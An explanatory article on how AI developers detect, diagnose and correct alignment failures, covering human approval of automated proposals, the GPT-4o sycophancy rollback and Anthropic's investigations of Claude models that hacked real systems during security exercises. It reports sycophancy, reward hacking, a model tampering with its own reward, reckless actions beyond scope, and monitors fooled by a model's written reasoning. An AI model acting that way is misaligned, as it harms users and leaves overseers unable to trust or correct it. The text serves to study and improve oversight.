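# Automated recommendations for correcting AI models after alignment failures

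## What does it mean for a system to recommend a correction?

A *recommendation* for correcting an AI model is a specific action that a system proposes, with its reasons, for someone else to accept or reject. AI developers, and the companies that use their models, watch those models for misbehaviour. When they find some, they can cut the model off, rewrite its instructions, train it further or leave it alone. People used to work out which to do by hand. Software, often a second AI model, can now go through the evidence, propose a particular change and sometimes make the change itself.

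In a hypothetical case, a broadband company has an assistant on its website that answers questions about contracts. In April, a customer writes that her contract ended in March, so she can surely cancel without a fee. The assistant has access to her record, which gives the end date as May, but it tells her she is right. She cancels, and the company charges her a fee. The assistant gives the correct month to customers who simply ask when their contract ends. It goes wrong only when a customer first states a mistaken belief, which it then confirms. Researchers call this sycophancy.

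### What there is to correct

The assistant runs on a language model, a very large calculation that takes in text and returns a probability for every word or word-fragment that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. These probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, the model's *weights*, which developers set by training. In the first and largest stage, they feed the model an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjust the weights so that the word that really came next gets a higher probability. The model learns to produce fluent text, but not to behave in any particular way. Developers then shape its behavior through *post-training*, in which they train it on examples of good answers, or let it attempt tasks and adjust the weights towards whatever scored well. This stage can make the model sycophantic if the people or models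 that do the scoring prefer agreeable answers. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and each copy is called a *checkpoint*.

A *deployed model* is a model in use by the public, customers or the developer's own staff. Its weights normally stay the same between conversations, while its input text varies. Software inserts standing instructions, called the *system prompt*, before each conversation. The broadband company's prompt might give the company's name, the tone to take and when to hand over to a person. Other software fetches the customer's record, keeps logs, filters some answers and connects the model to tools, such as the one that cancels a contract.

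The weights, the system prompt and the surrounding software can each be at fault, and engineers can correct each one separately. Editing the system prompt takes minutes, and anyone can read what changed. Further training changes the weights, but it takes longer and the changes are harder to read. A software change might remove the assistant's cancellation tool, so that a wrong answer about March does less damage. If the broadband company rents its model from a developer, the company controls the prompt and the software, while the developer controls the weights.

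How well a correction works can depend a good deal on where it is made. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) tried to remove sycophancy from an open model, Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct. When their automated agent retrained the weights, the model still gave in to mistaken users on 5.3% of test questions of a kind absent from its training. When the agent instead put twenty worked examples into the model's input, the model gave in on 35%. The experiment covered one small model and one kind of failure, so the size of the gap may differ for others.

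### From a flag to a verified change

The broadband company's correction passes through six stages: detect, diagnose, recommend, approve, carry out, verify.

A *detector* is anything that flags a possible failure, such as a monitor that reads live sessions or an audit before release. Here the detector is a language model that monitors chats for cases where the assistant confirmed something the customer's record contradicts. Some of its flags will be *false alarms*, raised on acceptable behaviour; for example, the customer may have been right and the record out of date. Detectors also miss failures. In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which a model had reached the internet during a security exercise, and found three break-ins to real computer systems. In September, Anthropic reported that the automated search had passed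 over a set of transcripts that included a fourth break-in.

Diagnosis means working out what kind of failure this is and where it comes from. An *alignment failure* is behaviour that goes against what the model's developer or user intended and is caused by the model's dispositions, not a lack of ability. OpenAI uses a wider definition. According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), the company has said that it will report "misalignment", meaning actions by AI systems that go against human intentions, which, read literally, includes incompetence. The distinction matters because the two causes need different corrections. An assistant that cannot read the date format in the customer's record needs a better record or a more capable model. The broadband assistant can read the date, since it answers the neutral question correctly, so its fault is a disposition to agree. To find the source of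 that disposition, a diagnostic system could rerun the flagged chats with parts of the system prompt removed. If half of the errors disappear when it removes a line telling the assistant to avoid contradicting customers, the prompt accounts for about half of the errors, and the rest probably come from the weights.

Diagnoses can be wrong even when experts make them with care. Anthropic at first described its three break-ins as closer to operational failures, because a configuration error had left the exercises open to the internet and the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. It withdrew that diagnosis six weeks later, after its researchers had rerun the models from points inside the transcripts with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. They concluded that the models had read the evidence selectively, in favour of carrying on, and had been reckless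 about harm. The first diagnosis calls only for a better-sealed test environment, but the second also calls for a change to the models. Anthropic attributed its mistake to relying on what Claude had said it believed. An automated diagnostician that reads the same statements can make the same mistake. One of Anthropic's newer monitors did so in a later test on the worst break-in, when it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

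For the broadband assistant, the system might then recommend deleting the line about contradicting customers, adding an instruction to check the record before confirming any date, and withholding the cancellation tool until tests show that the errors have stopped. Withholding the tool is *containment*, a correction that limits harm without changing the model. The two edits are a *repair*, a correction that changes how the model behaves. Further training would also be a repair. The system might instead have proposed a *rollback*, which replaces the current version of a model or its instructions with an earlier one, such as last month's system prompt. Developers also roll back weights. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* reported that in February 2026 Anthropic went back three days in the training of Claude Mythos Preview after it saw signs that the model was exploiting loopholes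 to collect reward.

The *approver* is the person or body with authority to accept a recommendation and have it carried out. The company's head of customer service could approve a new system prompt, but someone at the developer would have to approve new weights. Once the approver agrees, an engineer or a program puts the new prompt in place.

Verification then has to establish that the errors have stopped and that the repair has not caused others. In this case, the repaired assistant might contradict everyone, including customers who are right. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues tested conversations in which the user wrongly rejects a correct answer and conversations in which the user rightly points out a mistake. Because reading thousands of answers is slow, they used an *AI judge*, a language model that scores another model's behaviour, and told it in advance what the right response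 to each question looked like.

The questions should also come from a *held-out test*, one that played no part in producing or choosing the repair. Suppose the broadband company tries ten versions of the prompt and keeps the one that scores best on a set of sample chats. Some of that score will be luck, so the same chats can't give a fair estimate of how the chosen prompt will do. Zhang and colleagues' agent compared its attempts on one set of questions, so that set was not held out. For the final measurement, the researchers held out a further tenth of the question categories, which were of a noticeably different kind.

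An earlier paper, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), divided the process differently, into four stages borrowed from cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. Execution covers both deciding to restrict a model and putting the restriction into effect, while repairing the model waits until the last stage. In one of the paper's worked scenarios, a security team studies the data, decides to limit hourly use and imposes the limit. A separate stage for recommendations would add little to that scenario, because the same people propose the correction and decide on it. It becomes necessary when a machine proposes the correction and a person decides on it. The paper's preparation stage still applies in that case, because it includes settling in advance who has the authority to decide.

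### How much of the work the system does

Engineers have long had to divide such work between people and machines. An influential scheme by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank put automation on a single scale of ten levels, from a person doing everything to a machine acting alone. On this scale, more automation always means less human control. Sheridan later remarked, with some concern, that people had taken the published levels more seriously than he expected.

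*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) refined the question by applying it separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. In the broadband case, detection is mostly gathering information, and diagnosis is analysis. Recommendation and approval together make up the choice of an action. Verification repeats the gathering and analysis on the changed assistant.

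Four common designs differ mainly in the last two functions.

| Design | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert only | System | System raises the flag; a person looks for the cause | Person | Person |
| Several ranked proposals | System | System | System narrows the options and orders them; a person picks | Person, or the system once a person has picked |
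| One proposal | System | System | System picks; a person accepts or rejects | Person, or the system after approval |
| Action unless a person objects | System | System | System picks; a person can veto | System, when the waiting time is over |

A ranked list of corrections automates the choice less than a single proposal does, because the person still has to compare the options. A person given a single proposal only has to accept or reject it, and may never learn what the alternatives were.

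The last column can also vary without affecting the one before it. The head of customer service could approve a prompt edit, then let software publish it, test it and restore the old version if the test fails. She would still make the decision, even though software did most of the work. She has much less control over the decision under the fourth design, which counts her silence as consent even if she is asleep.

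Some systems go further than the fourth design and act before anyone can object. ITmedia's account of Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor models during evaluations for attempts to escape the test environment or reach the internet unexpectedly. When a classifier detects an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and notifies people. This is containment, and a mistaken block interrupts one test. A mistake would be much more serious if the same design were applied to the weights of a model with millions of users.

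### Two questions, and why they arise now

Whether a system should propose corrections depends on how good its proposals are, how they compare with what people would propose, and how much time they save. Who should decide on the proposals is a separate question, which depends on how much harm a wrong correction would do, whether anyone can undo it, and who is responsible for it. A company can accept machine-written proposals and still have a person make every decision. It can also let software apply a rule that people wrote, such as ending any session in which the assistant cancels a contract contrary to the record.

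The two questions affect each other. Parasuraman and colleagues observed that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and an approver who receives a finished proposal does a different job from one who starts with the raw chats. Because of *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept an automated system's advice without enough checking, the system could in practice make the decision even though the approver has the authority to make it.

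Both questions have become pressing partly because there are so many incidents. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for the news site Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The count rests on unnamed sources. According to Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), it combines real use with internal tests, some of which try to provoke misbehaviour, and it includes attempts that failed; most of the incidents are not known to have done any harm. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* pointed out that companies that can run their models hundreds of thousands of times should also expect large totals, since even a low failure rate yields many cases. But somebody has to sort the serious incidents from the trivial ones, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam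 Altman, has described his company's material as "petabytes of agent activity logs".

Anthropic reported that after it found the fourth break-in, it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person working 2,000 hours a year and spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 years. A hundred people could have done it in roughly nine months, but a minute is very little for this material, because the runs that contained the break-ins each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

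AI agents can now also write repairs and test them. Zhang and colleagues' agent starts from a single example of bad behaviour, works out what else might provoke it, generates training data, retrains the model and measures the result, with little human help.

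## What corrections are possible, and what does each cost if it is wrong?

A diagnosis can be wrong in two ways. The flagged behaviour may have been acceptable, so that any correction is wasted, or the failure may be real but have another cause, so that the correction does some damage and the failure continues. The amount of damage depends on the correction. If the broadband company withholds its assistant's cancellation tool because of a false alarm, some customers have to phone to cancel, and they complain. If the developer retrains the model because of the same false alarm, the model may start to answer differently on subjects unrelated to contracts, and months may pass before anyone notices.

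Nine corrections cover most of what developers and their customers can do. They are listed roughly from mildest to most drastic. One involves *training environments*, which are practice tasks with a program that scores the model's attempts.

| Correction | Speed | Behaviour it touches | Can it be undone? | Harm if the diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a session | Seconds | One conversation or task | Yes, by starting again, though unsaved work may go | One interrupted task |
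| Remove a tool or permission | Minutes | Every task that needs the tool | Yes, in minutes | Users lose a function |
| Restrict users or uses | Minutes to hours, if the developer can tell users apart | Everything the affected users do | Yes, though some customers may have left | Innocent users lose access |
| Change the system prompt | Minutes to write, longer to test | Potentially every conversation under that prompt | Yes, by restoring the old text | The real cause remains, and other answers may shift |
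| Add a filter | Days to weeks to build | Requests or answers that resemble the target | Yes, by switching it off | The filter blocks legitimate requests |
| Roll back | About a day for GPT-4o | Everything that changed since the older version | Yes, if the developer kept the newer version | Users lose improvements, and the older version may share the fault |
| Train further | Hours to weeks | Potentially everything the model does | The weights, yes, if the developer kept a checkpoint | New faults where nobody looked |
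| Remove faulty training environments | Weeks | Models still in training | Yes, but the lost time is gone | Delay, and less useful practice for the model |
| Withdraw the model | Minutes to hours | Everything | Usually, after days or weeks | Every user loses the service, and products built on it stop working |

### Restrictions and filters

O'Brien and colleagues catalogued most of the lighter corrections in 2023. A developer can ban particular users, or ban everyone except a list of approved ones. It can cap the number of prompts per hour, cut off web browsing, or reduce how much text the model takes in at once. It can also combine these restrictions, for example by removing one feature for most customers while outside auditors keep full access. Even a modest restriction can have side effects. If a developer lowers the limit on input length, any product that sends longer prompts breaks.

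A filter is a separate program, often a small AI model, that inspects requests or answers and blocks some of them. Anthropic used one in the summer of 2026 to bring back its flagship model, Claude Fable 5, which it had withdrawn after researchers at Amazon found a way round the model's safeguards against hacking. The problem was a weakness that users could exploit, not an alignment failure, but a filter against an alignment failure would have similar drawbacks. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), Anthropic did not change the model but added a classifier that recognises prompts of the reported kind and sends them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that this blocked the technique in more than 99% of test cases.

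The filter also flagged people who were doing nothing wrong. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reported Anthropic's warning that the filter might flag legitimate coding and debugging more often than before. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reported that when BridgeMind, a group that runs coding tests, retested the restored model, its debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. BridgeMind blamed the number of tasks that went to the older model, but the article noted that nobody had independently verified the scores. An early figure from Anthropic, relayed by Tech Jacks Solutions, put such fallbacks at under 5% of sessions on average, though it seems to predate the stronger filter. A low average is compatible with a steep drop on one test because a filter's mistakes cluster in a few kinds of work, so someone who debugs code all day may trigger it constantly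 while most users never do.

Users can report these mistakes only if they know a filter exists. Fable 5 launched with some safeguards that users could not see, which applied to developing frontier language models. After AI researchers objected, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make those safeguards visible.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter its users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

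The fault came from post-training. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it scores the model's answers with several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

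Before release, OpenAI ran the update on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the old version. The users with the update seemed to like it. They were also more likely to come back every day, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

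OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model and judge how it behaves. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a correct diagnosis before the launch and overrode it. On either account, OpenAI gave good metrics more weight than its testers' unease.

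The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, compared the old and new prompts, which someone had extracted. The old prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee first announced that the system prompt had caused "unintended behavior effects" and that the company had found an antidote. OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" line was not the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. The first diagnosis was wrong, or at least incomplete, but acting on it did little harm. The new prompt took effect quickly and, by OpenAI's account, mitigated much of the harm while engineers prepared a more thorough fix.

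On Monday OpenAI began to replace the model with an earlier version. The rollback took around 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Free users got the old model first and paying users got it later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder (2025). By then, about four days had passed since the update reached everyone.

The restored version, an update from late March, also had a flattery problem. Altman attributed the excessive flattery to "the last couple of" updates, which included that one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went no further back because it did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A rollback can only restore an existing version, with both its good and bad behaviour. Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that targeted fixes might reduce sycophancy a little, but that a full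 solution would need more substantial changes to how developers train models. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that the new model was cold.

### Further training and the review of training environments

OpenAI's April update was aimed at memory, fresher information and user satisfaction, but it also made the model flatter users. A repair can have similar side effects, because training that removes a fault adjusts the same weights as training that adds a feature. In February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a reward meant to encourage honesty, and the model learned to collect it by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. The model also wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It had apparently learned this in environments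 whose prompts did mention one. These habits were among the reasons for the three-day rollback of that model. Resuming from the earlier checkpoint would have produced the same habits again, so Anthropic also changed the environments.

An environment is faulty if a model can score well in it by cheating, or can't succeed in it without cheating. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, but a person had to rule on each flag, and the backlog was growing. Anthropic also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is doing.

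In April, Anthropic paused all changes to its production models' environments for roughly a month. The engineers responsible for the environments tested and fixed them, while other teams rebuilt the underlying software and the review process. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in use for faults such as rewards a model could get by cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and pass a new certification before it could be used in training again.

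The review also missed some flawed environments. Human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The monitors failed to flag others at all. Anthropic has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. This makes sense because leaving a faulty environment in place teaches the model to cheat, which is worse than losing some useful practice when a sound one is removed by mistake.

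To find out how much flawed environments teach a model, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. It then tested the model in scenarios where another language model simulated the outside world. The trained model broke out of its simulated test environment, attacked simulated company systems and tampered with its own reward. It also gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. In the simulated cybersecurity scenarios, it behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. Learning to cheat on training tasks can therefore lead to quite different kinds of misconduct. However, the experiment used a high concentration of flawed environments, so it gives little idea of how much harm a few of them do in an ordinary training mixture.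 Anthropic only suspects that its review prevented worse incidents.

Separately from the April freeze, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own, after the break-ins it disclosed in July. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anthropic told Axios, in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolation of its test systems. The training environments needed a modified monitor, because a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it might learn to evade the monitor. By 31 August, the outside tests and most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed a better version of the monitor.

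Removing a faulty environment does not fix a model that has already trained in it and is in use. That model must be contained or repaired separately. Removing an environment by mistake wastes the developer's time but hardly affects the public.

### Withdrawing a model

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government placed export controls on it and the related model Mythos 5, requiring Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. The order took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July. The Tech Portal reports that Mythos 5 came back only for a limited number of vetted American organisations.

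O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2023 that a developer can identify its paying users fairly easily, but may know nothing about the people who use other companies' products built on its model. A developer that can't tell its users apart has to restrict everybody or nobody.

People disagree about whether the withdrawal was worth it. Anthropic said that in its own tests, several less capable models could find the same software flaws. It also argued that if every isolated jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards) led to a withdrawal, hardly anyone could release an advanced model. The company had a commercial interest in that conclusion. But if the test results are right, the withdrawal kept users from the model for nearly three weeks and did very little to hinder attackers.

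Withdrawing a model becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before other businesses had built much on either. They worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models once these were built into many other products, including some whose interruption could be fatal.

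### Planning for corrections in advance

The four-stage framework of O'Brien and colleagues is largely meant to make such decisions easier by settling things early. In the *preparation* stage, a developer works out what could go wrong, sets the thresholds that will trigger a response, and writes down who may do what. In one scenario, a model starts hijacking other users' requests in the middle of the night, while the chief executive is asleep. The head of the security team can shut the model down because the plan already authorizes it.

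During *monitoring and analysis*, the developer collects data on the model's use and sorts the resulting alerts into real incidents, approved activities that look like incidents, and false alarms. During *execution*, the developer works out how serious the incident is, informs the relevant authorities and limits the damage, then starts on the root cause. During *recovery and follow-up*, the developer should return the model to service only after extensive testing, ideally with outsiders involved. The developer also reviews why it failed to catch the problem earlier.

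The paper's most practical advice is that a developer should agree with its customers in advance on a fallback in case the model becomes unavailable. This matters most where an interruption could hurt people. The fallback could be an earlier model, ordinary software without AI, or human staff. O'Brien and colleagues wanted contracts to require these plans and to give the developer an explicit right to restrict its model. They also conceded that for some uses, such as a decision to launch a nuclear weapon, it may be safer to limit the model's involvement from the start than to rely on a fallback.

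The paper predicts that developers will still hesitate. A company that restricts its model loses revenue, may lose customers to a less careful competitor, and may face legal claims if its contracts don't allow the restriction. The paper suggests refunds and service credits to keep customers' goodwill, and contracts that allow emergency restrictions. To address competition, it suggests that companies might pool their losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs.

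At the time, little of this was in place. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues checked the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023 and found that monitoring and incident response after release were among the main gaps (*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, 2023). Developers have since used several of the corrections in the catalogue, though not necessarily because of it. Fable 5 automatically falls back to an earlier model, Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5's return to vetted organisations limited access to approved users. Financial Express reported that Anthropic was also drafting a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a jailbreak is and how urgently to respond. O'Brien and colleagues had asked for an industry-wide approach of that kind.

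The disincentives to correction have proved real, but companies sometimes make corrections despite them. OpenAI kept a somewhat sycophantic version of GPT-4o for its other abilities. In October 2025, after GPT-5 had proved less popular with some users, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Anthropic, by contrast, gave up three days of training in February 2026 and froze its environments in April, before the July break-ins had led to any public pressure. Both of those corrections were internal, and no customer lost anything. Withdrawing a popular product over a failure that the public doesn't know about would be a harder test.

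### Why a wrong repair is harder to notice

O'Brien and colleagues warn that a repair, which they call remediation, may need a lot of testing. Containment needs less because engineers can usually say exactly what it affects, such as one session, account or tool. If they make a mistake, the people affected tend to complain, and someone can reverse it in minutes.

Repairs to the weights are different because a model has no separate set of weights for each kind of behaviour. Training that makes the broadband assistant less agreeable about contract dates changes weights that the assistant also uses to explain a bill or calm an angry customer. Engineers can measure the behaviour they set out to fix, but the training may also have changed behaviour that nobody was examining. A developer that has kept the earlier checkpoint can reverse the repair, but someone first has to notice the damage, and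 user feedback doesn't always reveal it. For example, the people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o before its release preferred it.

The distinction between containment and repair isn't perfectly clean. Withdrawing a model is containment, but it affects every user. A hidden filter can make mistakes unnoticed for a long time. A system prompt edit is a repair, but it is quick to undo. Containment also can't recall a dangerous answer that someone has already copied and shared, and it leaves the model's disposition in place, so the same failure may appear where the restriction doesn't apply.

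The more harm a correction would do if the diagnosis is wrong, the more likely the diagnosis must be to justify it. Suppose a correction prevents harm *H* if the diagnosis is right and causes harm *C* if it is wrong, and the diagnosis is right with probability *p*. The correction is worth making when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/(*H* + *C*). Let *H* be 100 units. If needlessly stopping a session causes 1 unit of harm, stopping it is worthwhile when the diagnosis has more than about a 1% chance of being right. If a needless withdrawal causes 300 units, the diagnosis must be more than 75% likely. O'Brien and colleagues similarly recommend a low threshold for gentle responses and a high one for severe ones, though they don't give numbers.

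For a repair, the approver doesn't know *C*. If it could be anywhere from 5 to 100, the required probability could range from about 5% to 50%, so even a well-calibrated diagnosis would not be enough to decide whether to go ahead. Testing the repaired model narrows the range, but only for the kinds of behaviour the tests cover.

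## How does a system get from a detected failure to a proposed correction?

A flag identifies a behaviour, but a correction has to act on its cause, and the same behaviour can have several causes. To find the right one, a diagnostic system or a team of researchers collects similar cases, varies the circumstances to see what triggers the behaviour, and looks for a source in the training data or inside the model. It then chooses a correction suited to that source. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) gives a detailed public example, an investigation of the four break-ins that Claude models committed during security exercises. People led the investigation, but language models did much of the searching, replaying and scoring.

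### Collecting similar cases

A single bad answer may be a fluke, because a language model generates its words partly at random. The broadband assistant might confirm a wrong date in one chat in a thousand or one in two, and a diagnostician needs more cases to tell which.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI collects cases from ChatGPT. AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then assess whether the model's behavior could have caused it. Such conversations were roughly twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behavior. For each case, the judge explains what went wrong and quotes evidence. In one, the model promised to work on a task in the background, gave delivery times, and admitted hours later that it couldn't do the work. In another, it wrote a spreadsheet macro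 that deleted entire rows in response to an ambiguous request. The judges then group the cases into themes. Without being told what to look for, they reproduced known differences between models, such as GPT-5 being less colloquial than GPT-4o but making fewer untrue statements.

More capable judges agreed better with human experts' labels. GPT-5 beat OpenAI's older o3 and o1 both at finding real failures without false alarms and at rating their severity. But a search based on the customer's mood would probably miss the broadband assistant's failures, because a customer who hears that she can cancel for free is pleased, and the chat is over by the time the bill arrives. Comparing the assistant's answers with the customer's record is a better way to detect sycophancy.

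After its first search missed one incident, Anthropic scanned a much larger set of transcripts for actions rather than moods, looking for signs of internet access such as public web addresses. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

That left only seven runs to study, by four models that Anthropic had trained months apart and in different ways. To get more cases, the researchers simulated an exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope and ran it 150 times. Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5, 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. The exercise was the same for every model, so it can't explain the difference between them. The absolute rates are less informative, because the AI system running the simulation was trying to provoke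 misconduct, and the models that did harm correctly treated the situation as fake in some way.

### Varying the circumstances

Anthropic used *resampling* to find out what had triggered the behaviour. Its researchers cut a transcript off shortly before a harmful action, edited the text the model would read, and had the model continue many times. In longer replays, another Claude model simulated the responses of outside systems. An AI judge counted how often the harmful action recurred. If the count falls after an edit, whatever the edit changed was probably helping to cause the behaviour.

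The three incidents Anthropic replayed had different triggers. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It acted against the company in about 69% of replays with the transcript unedited. Adding a record showing a long-established business made almost no difference (67%). A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read data. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero.

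Mythos 5 was much less responsive. Just before it committed to its plan, stronger signs of a real internet raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet, it never took the original route, though it looked for a simulated one in 22% of replays. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when it had just read the reminder, but only 40% of the time after three more turns. One instruction at the start is therefore a weak correction for a run that lasts ten hours or more.

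The remaining incident involved an unreleased research model that stopped its attack on its own once it recognised that it was attacking a real company. In July, Anthropic had cautiously treated this as a hopeful sign, because the model was its newest. But when the researchers replayed the end of the transcript, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. Anyone who had only the original transcript would have mistaken a rare outcome for the model's usual behaviour.

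Another experiment tested whether Mythos 5 was unable to recognise the real internet, which would have made the incident a failure of ability rather than alignment. The researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real for about 1% of its actions, and had treated it as part of a simulation for 72%. The comparison is slightly unfair because asking a model whether something is real makes it consider the question, but the result does show that the model could interpret the evidence.

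These results affect which correction makes sense. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) mostly proposed changes to the tests: validating the connections, monitoring the runs, stating the limits clearly and vetting outside partners more rigorously. Anthropic also planned some further training because of how far Mythos 5 had gone. The later diagnosis of biased reasoning and recklessness makes that training much more important.

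| Suspected cause | Evidence for it | Correction it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured test environment | All four exercises had internet access by mistake | Verify the isolation before each test and monitor runs live |
| Unclear limits | Opus 4.7 left the company alone when a note prohibited access | State what is in scope, as an instruction |
| No way to give up | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but the exit command didn't work | Check that tasks are solvable and that the exit works |
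| Biased reasoning and recklessness | Mythos 5 carried on after acknowledging that its target might be real | Train the model further |

These causes can all be real at once. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment, so isolating the environment was the right correction whichever diagnosis was true. The company also acted to contain the problem before it had a diagnosis, stopping all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began its review, one day before it had identified the three incidents it first disclosed.

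Isolation doesn't help when a model is supposed to have internet access. In a separate test in July, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 that access. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later judged the model's behaviour in that test severe because it used fake identities to submit malicious code.

Resampling has weaknesses. Each replay starts partway through, so the model sees its earlier misconduct and may continue it. The edits and simulated responses may be unrealistic. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, because a judge that is too strict in one condition will usually be too strict in the other.

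A simpler method is to ask the model about its behaviour, but its answers depend on how the question is asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers normally and in 27% when researchers described the question as private. Opus 4.7 claimed authorisation in 75% of its answers, but always conceded that it had none when researchers asked who had granted it.

The Anthropic monitor that accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, but about 50% once the researchers removed the reasoning from the transcript. By contrast, the monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if the model had not written about the harm it caused. It therefore seems sensible to have a system read each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without it, and send any disagreement between the two readings to a person.

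### Looking for the cause in training

After concluding that the models were disposed to reason in a biased way, Anthropic investigated why and found no single root cause.

The researchers scored eleven models for biased reasoning in twelve simulated scenarios, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is worst. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. Several older models scored worse than Mythos 5, including Opus 4.6. Yet in the simulated exercise, Opus 4.6 did severe harm in only 21% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. So biased reasoning, at least as these scenarios measure it, can't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. Recklessness or greater capability may account for some of the difference.

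They also searched records of *reinforcement learning*, the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. AI judges found mild biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of training attempts. In a typical case, the model recognised that a shortcut was forbidden but argued that the tests wouldn't check for it. If training had been rewarding such reasoning, the rate should have risen over time, but it stayed flat or fell.

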